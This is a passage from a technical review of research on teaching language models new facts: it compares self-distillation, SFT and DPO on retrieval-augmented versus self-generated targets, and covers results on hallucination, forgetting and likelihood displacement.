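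The reward depends on what the document contains. If the document doesn't mention a marriage, the teacher can rely only on the model's memory, and it may give an invented husband about the same probability as the student did. A factuality judge would mark that claim as unsupported.

### How grading differs from writing the target

Ordinary context distillation, in which the teacher writes the answer, is the same as training on retrieval-augmented targets. The only change to the formula is that $y$ comes from $\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,z)$ instead of from the student.

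Some versions of context distillation compare the teacher's and student's full next-word probabilities, while others apply SFT to the teacher's text. On average, the two losses differ only by the teacher's uncertainty about the next word, which doesn't depend on the student. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried both on a chemistry task in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, and the students scored 65.3% and 65.0%.

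The argument for grading is that the student gets corrections in situations it will face when answering questions. A student trained only on the teacher's text gets no examples of what to do after one of its own mistakes. When it answers a question, an early mistake can produce text unlike anything in its training, which leads to more mistakes. Grading also leaves most of the wording to the student, so it should reduce the contrast in style that may have harmed the *FLAME* pilot.

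However, the teacher has to continue from what the student has already written. After "She was born in Vienna", the continuation "the capital of Austria" is likely with or without the article, so the teacher has little to correct. On the chemistry task, Talaei and colleagues found that the average disagreement between teacher and student was 3.3 times as large in the first quarter of the student's answers as in the last. Beyond token 512, it was one-seventeenth as large as at tokens 5 to 8. When the teacher wrote the text in their Wikipedia experiment, the disagreement stayed high throughout.

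They therefore let the teacher supply the next token wherever its probabilities differ from the student's by more than a chosen threshold. The student writes the rest. In the example, the teacher would probably write "Trieste", and the student's next sentence would then follow from the right city. Training still compares the two models at every token. On one set of questions, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early in training and between 1% and 5% by the end.

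### New facts

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, events that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct could not have seen in training. GPT-5 read each article and wrote questions that required several pieces of information, along with their answers. One version of the Qwen model was trained on GPT-5's answers with SFT. These were retrieval-augmented targets, but they came from a much stronger model than the one that wrote the targets in the *FLAME* pilot. For SDFT, the teacher had both the article and GPT-5's answer in its prompt and graded the student's own attempts.

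The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Strict" requires every detail to be right, while "lenient" allows omissions but no false statements. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depend on the new facts without naming the event.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, with the right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |
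| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| SFT on GPT-5's answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |

SDFT came close to the accuracy of a model given the article. All of its answers passed the lenient standard, so its remaining errors under the strict one were omissions. After SFT, 5% of the answers failed even the lenient standard. SDFT's advantage was larger on indirect questions, which suggests that the student could use the facts in new contexts rather than only repeat GPT-5's answers.

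The result depended heavily on giving the teacher GPT-5's answer as well as the article. When the teacher had only the retrieved article, which is the simplest form of the hybrid, strict accuracy fell to 75%, below the 80% for SFT on answers from a stronger model. Shenfeld and colleagues did not run the closest comparison, SFT on answers that the Qwen model itself wrote from the article. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a document-reading teacher improves factual accuracy more by grading the model's answers or by writing answers for it to train on.

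Talaei and colleagues came closer to that comparison, because the same teacher either wrote the training answers or graded the model's own. They used a newer model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, and gave the teacher the correct answer to each question but no document. One set of questions covered Cyclone Ditwah, one of the 2025 disasters, and the other an invented company memo. Each set had about 1,130 training questions and 100 test questions, and they trained every version three times.

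On the cyclone questions, the model learned faster from the teacher's text, reaching 78% with about a fifth of the training tokens that grading needed. Its score then levelled off, and grading ended higher. On the memo, training on the teacher's text ended with a score close to that of the mixed method, which was 1.35 points behind grading. With 100 test questions, that gap is one or two answers. The mixed method matched grading on the cyclone questions with 38% fewer training tokens, and used 48% fewer on the memo. Talaei and colleagues chose each method's settings on the same questions they used for the final test, so all of these scores may be slightly too high.

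These results support grading over SFT for storing particular facts, with a clearer advantage on the disaster articles than on the memo. They do not show whether the student makes fewer false claims about other subjects, which the *FLAME* pilot measured, because every direct question was about an event or document from the training set.

*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a cleaner way to study recall. The teacher is the frozen base model with the document in its prompt, so it differs from the untrained student only in the information it has. The paper measures closed-book recall while varying answer length and the amount of branching at each token, both of which could matter for grading. A name that takes several tokens is harder to teach because the teacher can correct the second token properly only after the student has written the first.

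Grading also takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of SFT, according to Shenfeld and colleagues, because the student has to write new answers throughout training. The teacher must be good at using its prompt, too. On chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored 4 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter one.

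### Facts the model already had

A model that learns new facts may lose old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested for this loss after teaching skills, but reported no such test for the disaster articles. Talaei and colleagues tested for it after chemistry training. Both groups used Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and the same multiple-choice chemistry questions, which require reasoning as well as recall. The table shows accuracy on those questions, on MMLU, on TruthfulQA, and averaged over six general tests that include MMLU and TruthfulQA.

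| Study and training | Chemistry | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld: untrained | 32.1 | 71.7 | 47.9 | 65.5 |
| Shenfeld: SFT on GPT-4o's answers | 66.2 | 64.6 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| Shenfeld: SDFT | 70.2 | 70.7 | 46.5 | 64.5 |
| Talaei: untrained | 34.2 | 71.8 | 47.9 | 66.0 |
| Talaei: SFT on the teacher's answers | 65.0 | 69.8 | 40.9 | 59.3 |
| Talaei: grading only | 71.0 | 69.9 | 43.1 | 61.5 |
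| Talaei: grading, with some words from the teacher | 73.5 | 71.1 | 44.7 | 64.6 |

MMLU scores are the best evidence here about retained facts. They fell 7 points after SFT on GPT-4o's answers but only 2 after SFT on answers from the model's own privileged copy. The two studies used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with Finlayson and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own wording does less damage. In Talaei and colleagues' experiment, grading preserved MMLU scores no better than training on the teacher's text did.

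In Talaei and colleagues' grading run, most of the drop in the average (last column) came from IFEval, which tests instruction following rather than factual accuracy. The IFEval score fell from 72.9 to 49.5. Their mixed method avoided most of this loss, but they also trained it with a lower learning rate, which may have reduced forgetting by itself.

In all three of Shenfeld and colleagues' skill experiments, TruthfulQA scores fell by 8 to 11 points after SFT and by less than 2 after SDFT. Chaduvula and colleagues saw a similar fall after SFT on correct answers from other sources. Grading the model's own answers may therefore protect it from picking up common misconceptions, although a multiple-choice test doesn't show what the model would write in a long answer.

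*RoCo-ACE* (2026) measures both newly injected facts and retained abilities, with SDFT as one of its baselines. Its method fills a gap in grading by adding a small amount of training on the reference text for important facts that the student's own answers miss. If the student never mentions the botanist's main discovery, for example, the teacher can make the first words of a sentence about it more likely, but it has no student-written sentence to correct.

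### Whether the extra information does the teaching

In August and September 2026, several papers questioned why self-distillation works. A document in the teacher's prompt supplies facts, but it also changes the length, style and confidence of what the teacher would write. The student could improve because of the facts or because of these other changes.

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested in mathematics whether a teacher helps because it has the solution or because the added context changes how it behaves. They gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that the example was not a hint for the current one. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, Qwen3 8B scored 28.5% before training, 45.0% after learning from a teacher with the right solution and 55.8% after learning from one with the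 unrelated solution. Across three models and three tests, the unrelated solution gave the highest average in eight of nine comparisons.

The teacher's context still mattered. Accuracy fell significantly when the teacher's prompt contained physics examples, and many answers repeated endlessly. In a test with Qwen3 4B, a teacher with no added context reduced the AIME 2024 score from 23.2% to 1.2%.

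In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) also studied mathematics. They built a set of 5,319 problems and gave the teacher references ranging from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. Qwen3 1.7B gained 1.8 points on problems from the set when the teacher had no reference, 2.4 with the full trace and 3.1 with a polished solution. Even the polished solution's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The teacher could still help without a reference because it used a mode that reasons at length, while the student answered directly. In Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, the full trace added a clearer 2 points midway through training.

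Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, replaced full mathematical solutions with short hints, such as the name of a method or the category of the problem. The best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one, but not for the smallest model. The answer alone came within 0.2 points of the full solution for the two larger models. The full solution changed the teacher's predictions most but didn't produce the best student at those sizes. A large disagreement between teacher and student therefore doesn't reliably indicate a useful correction, which is a reason to be cautious about using disagreement to decide when the teacher writes.

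The models in all three papers were trained on mathematics, and none of the papers tested the recall of facts. Their main result cannot explain how Shenfeld and colleagues' student learned about the 2025 disasters. A model may already be able to solve a mathematics problem and need only a better method, but it cannot find out where a flood happened by changing its method. An article about a different flood would not help, nor would a hint that the question concerns a place.

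The objection is stronger for facts that a model sometimes gets right and for the accuracy of long answers. A teacher with an article in its prompt may teach the student to write shorter or more careful biographies, whatever the article contains. Researchers could test this by giving the teacher an article about the wrong person. If the student's precision on new people rose as much as it did with the correct article, the gain would have come from the teacher's style rather than the facts in the article.

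The student can also copy harmful habits from the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed these phrases, but it would not stop a student from copying the teacher's tendency to give exact dates, because dates occur throughout an answer. With grading, as with SFT on retrieval-augmented targets, the student may therefore learn to give dates that its own knowledge doesn't support.

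### How much to learn and how much to keep

In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) challenge the claim that grading is simply better than SFT. They ran 1,200 experiments with Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 3 3B, varying who wrote the training answers, which version of KL they used and how closely the teacher's weights followed the student's. The tasks were tool use, chemistry questions and three exercises in spatial reasoning or arithmetic. None of the tasks tested recall of new facts.

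Models trained with SFT learned the new task best in most cases, but scored 3 to 21 points lower on general tests than self-distilled models. The exceptions were Qwen's tool use and chemistry, two of the tasks on which Shenfeld and colleagues reported that SDFT did better on both measures. For a given amount of learning, most forms of self-distillation retained more than SFT did. A developer who cares only about the new material might still choose SFT.

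In self-distillation, whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers made little difference to retention, with a median gap of under one point. It mattered more for learning when a task contradicted what the student already did, such as arithmetic in base nine. On such tasks, teacher-written answers added a median of 8 points. The student's own answers stayed close to its old behavior, so the teacher had few chances to demonstrate the new behavior.

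Something similar might happen with a firmly held false belief, such as Gemma 2's usual answer that BMW makes the Volvo B58 bus. In a long answer, the model might go on to describe BMW's history, and a teacher grading that text would have little chance to teach the right answer. But this is an inference from arithmetic and spatial puzzles, and a false belief about one bus is much narrower than a habit of counting in tens.

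The teacher's weights had the largest effect on learning. Shenfeld and colleagues moved them slowly toward the student's weights, because a frozen teacher did worse and a teacher that matched the student at every step made training unstable. Zuin and colleagues found that the best update speed depended on the task and model. On Qwen, the fastest speed they tried left accuracy on every task at or below where it started. Update speed would matter for facts too, since a teacher that follows the student can pick up the student's errors.

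### Long factual answers remain untested

No known published experiment compares this method with both retrieval-augmented and self-generated targets on long factual answers. Talaei and colleagues say their tests cover relatively short answers, and they capped answers to the factual questions at 512 tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues used questions that each required several facts but had a reference answer to check against, unlike an open request for a biography.

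The results may not carry over unchanged. The teacher's corrections weaken in long answers, and they depend on a document that covers what the student wrote about. A wrong passage could also do considerable harm. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher's prediction at each token as the complete solution rather than just a direction for improvement. If the retriever fetched an article about a different botanist with the same name, the loss would push the student all the way towards the wrong botanist's birthplace.

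A developer who still plans to use retrieval at answer time faces a further problem. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting the original context back in a trained student's prompt can make the student get questions wrong that it answered correctly without the context.

The missing test could follow the design of the *FLAME* pilot. One model would write biographies of the same 500 people, with the same Wikipedia passages available in every condition. In the first condition, the writer of the training targets would see the passages. In the second, a factuality judge would use them to rank the model's own biographies. In the third, a teacher would use them to grade the model's biographies token by token. Researchers would then count supported and unsupported claims in closed-book biographies of the 500 people and of people the model had not trained on. If grading taught the model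 facts without encouraging it to guess, supported claims about the 500 would rise, while unsupported claims about the others would stay level or fall.

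## Why retrieval-augmented targets can increase false claims

Lin and colleagues suspected that training on facts the model didn't know caused the harm in their pilot. This could happen in more than one way. The model may learn to give details as if it had read about the subject, or it may memorise the new facts and lose some old ones. DPO may also do harm in a way that has little to do with facts, if the model learns how text written with retrieved passages differs from its own text and exaggerates the difference. These explanations differ on which claims should go wrong and whether SFT or DPO should do more damage.

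### Imitating a writer who has read the passage

The imitation argument goes back at least to Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning means training a model to copy demonstrations, as SFT does. Gao pointed out that the demonstrator may have knowledge that the model lacks. For example, a person with good common sense rarely has to ask about everyday matters, so a model that copies this person will rarely ask either, even when it should. Instead, it guesses the missing information and acts as confidently as the person did, so its output doesn't show that it guessed.

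John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts. Training a model to give the genre of *Star Wars* teaches it to answer from the graph if the genre is there, but training it to give the correct title of the Han Solo spin-off film when the graph lacks that title teaches it to answer even when it doesn't have the fact. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on a larger model's text.

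The SFT loss leads to the same conclusion. As before, the teacher $\pi_T(y\mid x,z)$ sees the passages and the student doesn't, but here the teacher writes the training text. Suppose the student knows nothing about a group $g$ of people, so that their names don't help it predict what the passages contain. Its average loss on the group is

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\sum_y \bar\pi(y\mid g)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid g), \qquad \bar\pi(y\mid g)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\in g}\big[\pi_T(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

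Here $\bar\pi$ is the average of the teacher's answers over all the people and passages in the group. The loss equals the entropy of $\bar\pi$, which the student cannot change, plus the KL divergence between $\bar\pi$ and $\pi_\theta$, which is zero only when the two are equal. Unless the student memorises individual names, it therefore minimises the loss by reproducing the teacher's average. Gao shows that drawing an answer from such an average is the same as picking a passage at random and then writing as if it were the right one.

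Suppose a group of obscure botanists were born in equal numbers in Trieste, Vienna, Graz and Zagreb. The teacher always copies the right city from the passage. Before training, the student named a city in 40% of its biographies and left the birthplace out of the rest.

| Student | Leaves it out | Right city | Wrong city | Loss on the birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 30% | 2.30 |
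| After ideal SFT | 0% | 25% | 75% | 1.39 |

Training lowers the loss but raises the number of false birthplaces from 30 to 75 per hundred botanists. A quarter of the student's guesses are correct both before and after training, but the student now guesses every time because the teacher's answers always included a birthplace. Real birthplaces have far more than four possible values, so real guesses would usually be wrong more often than in this example.

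If the targets were the student's own samples, $\bar\pi$ would already equal the student's distribution, so SFT would change nothing on average and the student would still name a wrong city 30% of the time. By this argument, training on self-generated targets leaves the student's existing guesses in place without teaching it new ones.

### Blind guesses on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (a different group from the one that wrote *EVER*) tested this kind of averaging in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They proposed that a model learns one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar training questions and reuses it when a new question is unfamiliar. This guess is the distribution of answers that gives the lowest loss across those training questions, which with SFT is the average of their targets.

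Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while the answers to familiar questions still used all four letters. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

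In a second test, on TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the pre-trained model and measured the question's unfamiliarity by how many were wrong. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" in place of the true answers to unfamiliar questions, instead answered "I don't know" more often as familiarity fell. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" targets, but on randomly chosen questions, and its behaviour did not vary with familiarity, so the effect depended on which questions had those targets.

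They found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, where the reward takes the place of the target. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. On a four-option question where the model can only guess at random, guessing therefore scores $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average. The model guessed when declining to answer also scored −3, but declined when doing so scored 0. Unlike the SFT loss, a reward can therefore favor declining over guessing.

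These results are good evidence that a model copies the style of its unfamiliar training examples. Retrieval-augmented biographies of obscure people are specific and confident, but a pre-trained model's own biographies have much the same style because the model invents details. Imitation should therefore cause a large difference between the effects of the two kinds of target only if the retrieved passages lead the writer to include more details, or details that are harder to guess.

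### Learning new facts can damage old ones

The imitation argument applies to people the student has learned nothing about. It does not explain why the student would forget where a famous person was born, because the student can still predict the answer from a familiar name. But experiments with short questions have found this kind of forgetting.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions about 12 types of fact, such as where a place is. Before training, they tested the model on each question with ten different prompts. Each prompt produced one greedy answer, for which the model always takes its most probable next token, and 16 randomly sampled ones. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

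- **Highly known:** every greedy answer is correct.
- **Maybe known:** some greedy answers are correct.
- **Weakly known:** no greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is.
- **Unknown:** none of the answers is correct.

Unknown facts made up 36% of the collection. Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on facts in none of the sets. Some runs stopped when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. Others continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every training answer. The table shows the percentage of correct test answers after training on a single category.

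| Training facts | All test facts, early stop | All test facts, 50 passes | Highly known test facts, early stop | Highly known test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known test facts wrong. The best facts to train on were those it already got right some of the time. A developer who selects the best of a model's own samples often trains on such facts, because selection only makes a difference when the samples give different answers.

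The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped early, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples from a mixed set made almost no difference to accuracy. With 50 passes, their presence did clear harm. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relation with a regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

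Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, as fractions of the training set. If half of the set is unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6%. Once the model has learned the rest, its predicted accuracy drops to 36.4%. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. The coefficients were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0) for seven types of fact that were not in the training data, so learning where an unfamiliar place is can make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

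*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) also reports that short training on unknown facts need not do harm. It compares Llama 3.2 3B trained for three passes on all the examples with the same model trained only on examples it was judged to know already. Dropping the unknown examples lowered accuracy from 31.0% to 29.5% on general questions and from 20.4% to 17.2% on medical ones, but raised it from 62.7% to 63.9% on science questions. However, the filtered training sets were smaller, which may have hidden a benefit of filtering.

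It is hard to say how much training in the *FLAME* pilot corresponds to early stopping. Each person had ten retrieval-augmented biographies, so a birthplace from the retrieved passages could appear ten times in a single pass. The model may have memorised such facts in far fewer passes than if each had appeared only once per pass.

A model can still forget facts when it is trained only on facts it partly knows. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on maybe-known facts, then sorted all the facts again by how well the model knew them. Of the 34,426 facts that had been highly known, 7,144 (21%) dropped to a lower category, compared with 14% for Llama 3 8B. Some of these facts would have changed category anyway because the test involves random sampling, but Li and colleagues repeated the test on the model without fine-tuning and attribute a significant part of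 the change to fine-tuning. Training on self-generated targets may therefore also make the model forget some of what it knew.

### Interference or a habit of guessing

Gekhman and colleagues interpret their results as the model learning to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argue instead in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) that new facts interfere with old ones stored in a similar form. They trained models on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested them on other highly known facts that were not in the training set. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the unknown facts were left out of training.

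They also trained different parts of the network separately. In each block, attention layers move information between words, while feed-forward layers process each word's representation and seem to hold much of the factual knowledge.

| What training could change | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
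| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Everything, without unknown facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When training updated only the attention layers, the model learned to answer questions in the right format and kept nearly all of the facts it already knew, but it learned almost none of the new ones. This would suit a developer who wants the style of retrieval-augmented targets and doesn't need the model to learn their facts.

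Kaplan and colleagues' other remedy allows the model to learn the facts. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained on everything with a penalty for drifting away from the copy's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D\big(\pi_{\text{frozen}}\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

$D$ is the KL divergence, averaged over the words of the training answers. Kaplan and colleagues also call this self-distillation, but the frozen copy sees no extra information, unlike the document-reading teacher described earlier, and is used only to preserve old predictions. The drop in performance on held-out facts shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Penalising changes to the weights was much less effective.

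Both remedies also helped with Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers. After ordinary SFT on 15,000 of its examples, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the peak. The gap was 1.7 points with the penalty and 0.9 points with attention-only training. The model trained with the penalty also followed instructions slightly better than the ordinary SFT model, while the attention-only model did somewhat worse.

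Kaplan and colleagues investigated why the forgetting happens by teaching the model invented places and their countries. Some of the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both conditions. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 points at any scale with identifiers.

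They also made partly random names. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew from 2.1 points for pure identifiers to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones. Before training, the model's internal representations of the invented names were already more similar to those of real cities for the names with larger losses.

A simple picture of memory explains this pattern. Suppose the model represents each place $j$ by a vector $k_j$, its key, and each country $y$ by a vector $u_y$. Learning that an invented place $j$ is in country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for a real place $h$ by about

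$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a-\bar u\rangle\;\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar u$ is the average country vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are inner products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. The last factor measures how much the two places' keys overlap. Since Bergadena and Milan have similar keys, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. An identifier pushes just as hard towards Greece but has little overlap with Milan.

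Kaplan and colleagues say this result is hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation, in which training on any unknown fact teaches the model to guess. Both conditions rewarded the model equally often for answers it could not have known, but only the name-like places did much harm. This counts against the simplest form of the imitation argument.

The experiment doesn't rule out a more careful version of the argument. An identifier looks nothing like a real place name, so the model (the student in the earlier derivation) can tell the two apart. It can learn to guess about identifiers and still answer from memory about Milan. Bergadena is harder to tell apart from a real place, so the habit of guessing could spread to real places, especially similar ones. The experiment also tested only facts that the model knew well. Imitation should produce false claims mostly about people the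 model knows little about, so this test would miss them.

### The model may pay less attention to the name

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, offer a mechanism that could connect guessing and forgetting. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pre-training, so that they could tell exactly which facts the model had learned. They then fine-tuned it for three passes on questions about people it had learned about, except that every question about one type of fact, such as the subject of study, concerned a person it had not.

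Accuracy on that type of fact about known people fell by more than half. The harm occurred well before 50 passes, so early stopping may not always be enough. But the model had only recently learned the test facts, which may be easier to disturb than facts from its original pre-training.

The harm was worst when all the training examples of one type were unknown to the model. Even a few such examples did a lot of damage, though adding known examples reduced the harm. A set of biographies could easily have this problem, because the model may know most of the subjects' professions but none of their schools.

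Dang and colleagues measured the model's attention to the person's name as it began to state the fact. As the share of unknown facts rose, both attention to the name and accuracy fell. A model that barely uses the name has to rely on the rest of the sentence, so after "she was born in" it will write a typical place. This resembles the blind guess that Kang and colleagues described, but it also affects familiar people.

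The evidence that lost attention to names causes the errors is mixed. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values, accuracy recovered considerably on the affected type of fact and on real facts from Wikidata. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to names was even lower than without the penalty. A simpler remedy was to use only known facts for the last 20% of the training data, which brought accuracy on the invented people close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random helped less.

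The errors spread mainly through shared wording. After the model learned unknown facts in one reasoning task, its performance on that task dropped by 25.6%. On variants with similar wording, performance dropped by 18.8% when the meaning was the same and 16.6% when it was different. On variants with different wording, the drops were only 6.7% and 5.9%, respectively. Biographies use the same few phrases for births, schools and careers, so errors learned from one person's biography could easily spread to another's.

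### How DPO exaggerates the difference between two writers

DPO can increase false claims even if the model knows every fact in the preferred answers, because the model can lower the loss by learning any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected texts.

The formula shows how far this can go. Suppose training can change only one habit, the number $f(y)$ of names and dates in a biography, and that it does so through a single weight $a$:

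$$\pi_a(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{a f(y)}}{Z_a(x)}, \qquad \Delta_a(y_w)-\Delta_a(y_l) = a\,\big[f(y_w)-f(y_l)\big]$$

$Z_a(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and it cancels in the margin. If every preferred biography has ten more names and dates than its rejected partner, $a=2$ gives a margin of 20 and, with $\beta=0.1$, a loss of 0.13. Doubling $a$ reduces the loss to 0.02, and further increases always reduce it slightly more. Even at $a=2$, each additional name makes a biography about seven times more probable relative to the reference model.

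If the target biographies contain 25 names and dates on average, SFT loss is lowest when the model's biographies do too. DPO trains the model to favor the preferred answers over the rejected ones but doesn't set a number to match, so the model can end up including more names and dates than the preferred answers do.

Pairs in which both answers come from the same source largely avoid the problem. If the more accurate of two biographies has more names in half of the pairs and fewer in the other half, the updates to $a$ cancel, and the model has to learn from something that does correlate with accuracy. But if accurate biographies tend to be shorter, self-generated pairs will train the model to write less.

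Training a real network changes many tendencies at once and stops after a limited number of steps, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect. The effect could explain why DPO made the biographies in the pilot longer. But retrieved passages had not made the base model's biographies longer, so the tendency that DPO amplified can't have been the number of claims. It may have been an encyclopaedic style or a preference for certain kinds of detail, which then led to more claims. Lin and colleagues did not measure these features.

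### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The probability of the preferred answer can also fall during DPO, as in outcome B of the earlier example. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

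A made-up example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a model places words on a scale of negativity, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. To make "No" more probable than "Never", training moves the model's internal state one step down the scale. This lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and of "No" by 1, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. "No" has gained on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most, because moving away from "Never" also meant moving away from the negative meaning it shares with "No".

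Razin and colleagues extend this reasoning to longer answers with a measure of how alike two answers are to the model:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. Pairs with a high score contributed most to the fall in probability. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the high-scoring pairs prevented this drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

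The preferred answer tends to lose more probability when the two answers are more alike. Two biographies that a model wrote from the same prompt would seem more alike than a pair in which only one was written with retrieved passages. Likelihood displacement might therefore be worse for self-generated pairs, even though those pairs worked in the pilot. But biographies that look different to a reader may still be close in the model's internal vectors, so only a measurement on both sets of pairs could show which set is more affected. Without that measurement, displacement explains how DPO can fail on true answers, but not why it failed on one set of pairs and worked on the other.

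### A parallel from models that describe images

A related problem is that models that answer questions about images can mention objects that aren't in the picture. Developers often have a person or a stronger model correct such an answer, then use the corrected version as the preferred one. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO can hardly learn from these corrections if the original model would almost never have written them.

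Suppose a corrected answer has a log-probability of −300 under the reference model, and a few training steps raise it to −260. With $\beta=0.1$ and no change in the rejected answer, the weight DPO gives this pair in the gradient has now fallen to less than 4% of its starting value, because the corrected answer is much more probable than it was under the reference. Yet it is still so improbable that the model will never write it. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can "never" learn an answer to which the reference gives a probability of almost zero, though this is strictly true only in the limit as that probability approaches zero. Every long answer has a tiny probability, including the model's own, so corrected answers differ from the model's own only in how improbable they are.

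To remedy this, Yang and colleagues have the model answer a question about an image, then have GPT-4V correct the errors with as few changes as possible. SFT makes the corrected answers more probable, and DPO starts from the resulting model, which also serves as DPO's reference model. With 4,800 examples, this method reduced the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B on AMBER, a test of image descriptions, by a further 13.26% compared with the previous best method, which used 16,000 examples. They also report that DPO did significantly worse without the SFT step.

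The image is in the prompt during both training and answering, so the model doesn't have to memorise the correction. The wording of a target can therefore make DPO less effective even when the evidence is available. But if Yang and colleagues are right, a model trained with DPO should learn too little from unfamiliar answers, whereas the pilot's model became much less accurate. The pilot also seems to have included their remedy, since each DPO run probably started from a model trained with SFT on the same kind of target. If so, the minimal corrections may matter more than the additional SFT, or the remedy may work only when the student can see the evidence.

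### What each explanation predicts

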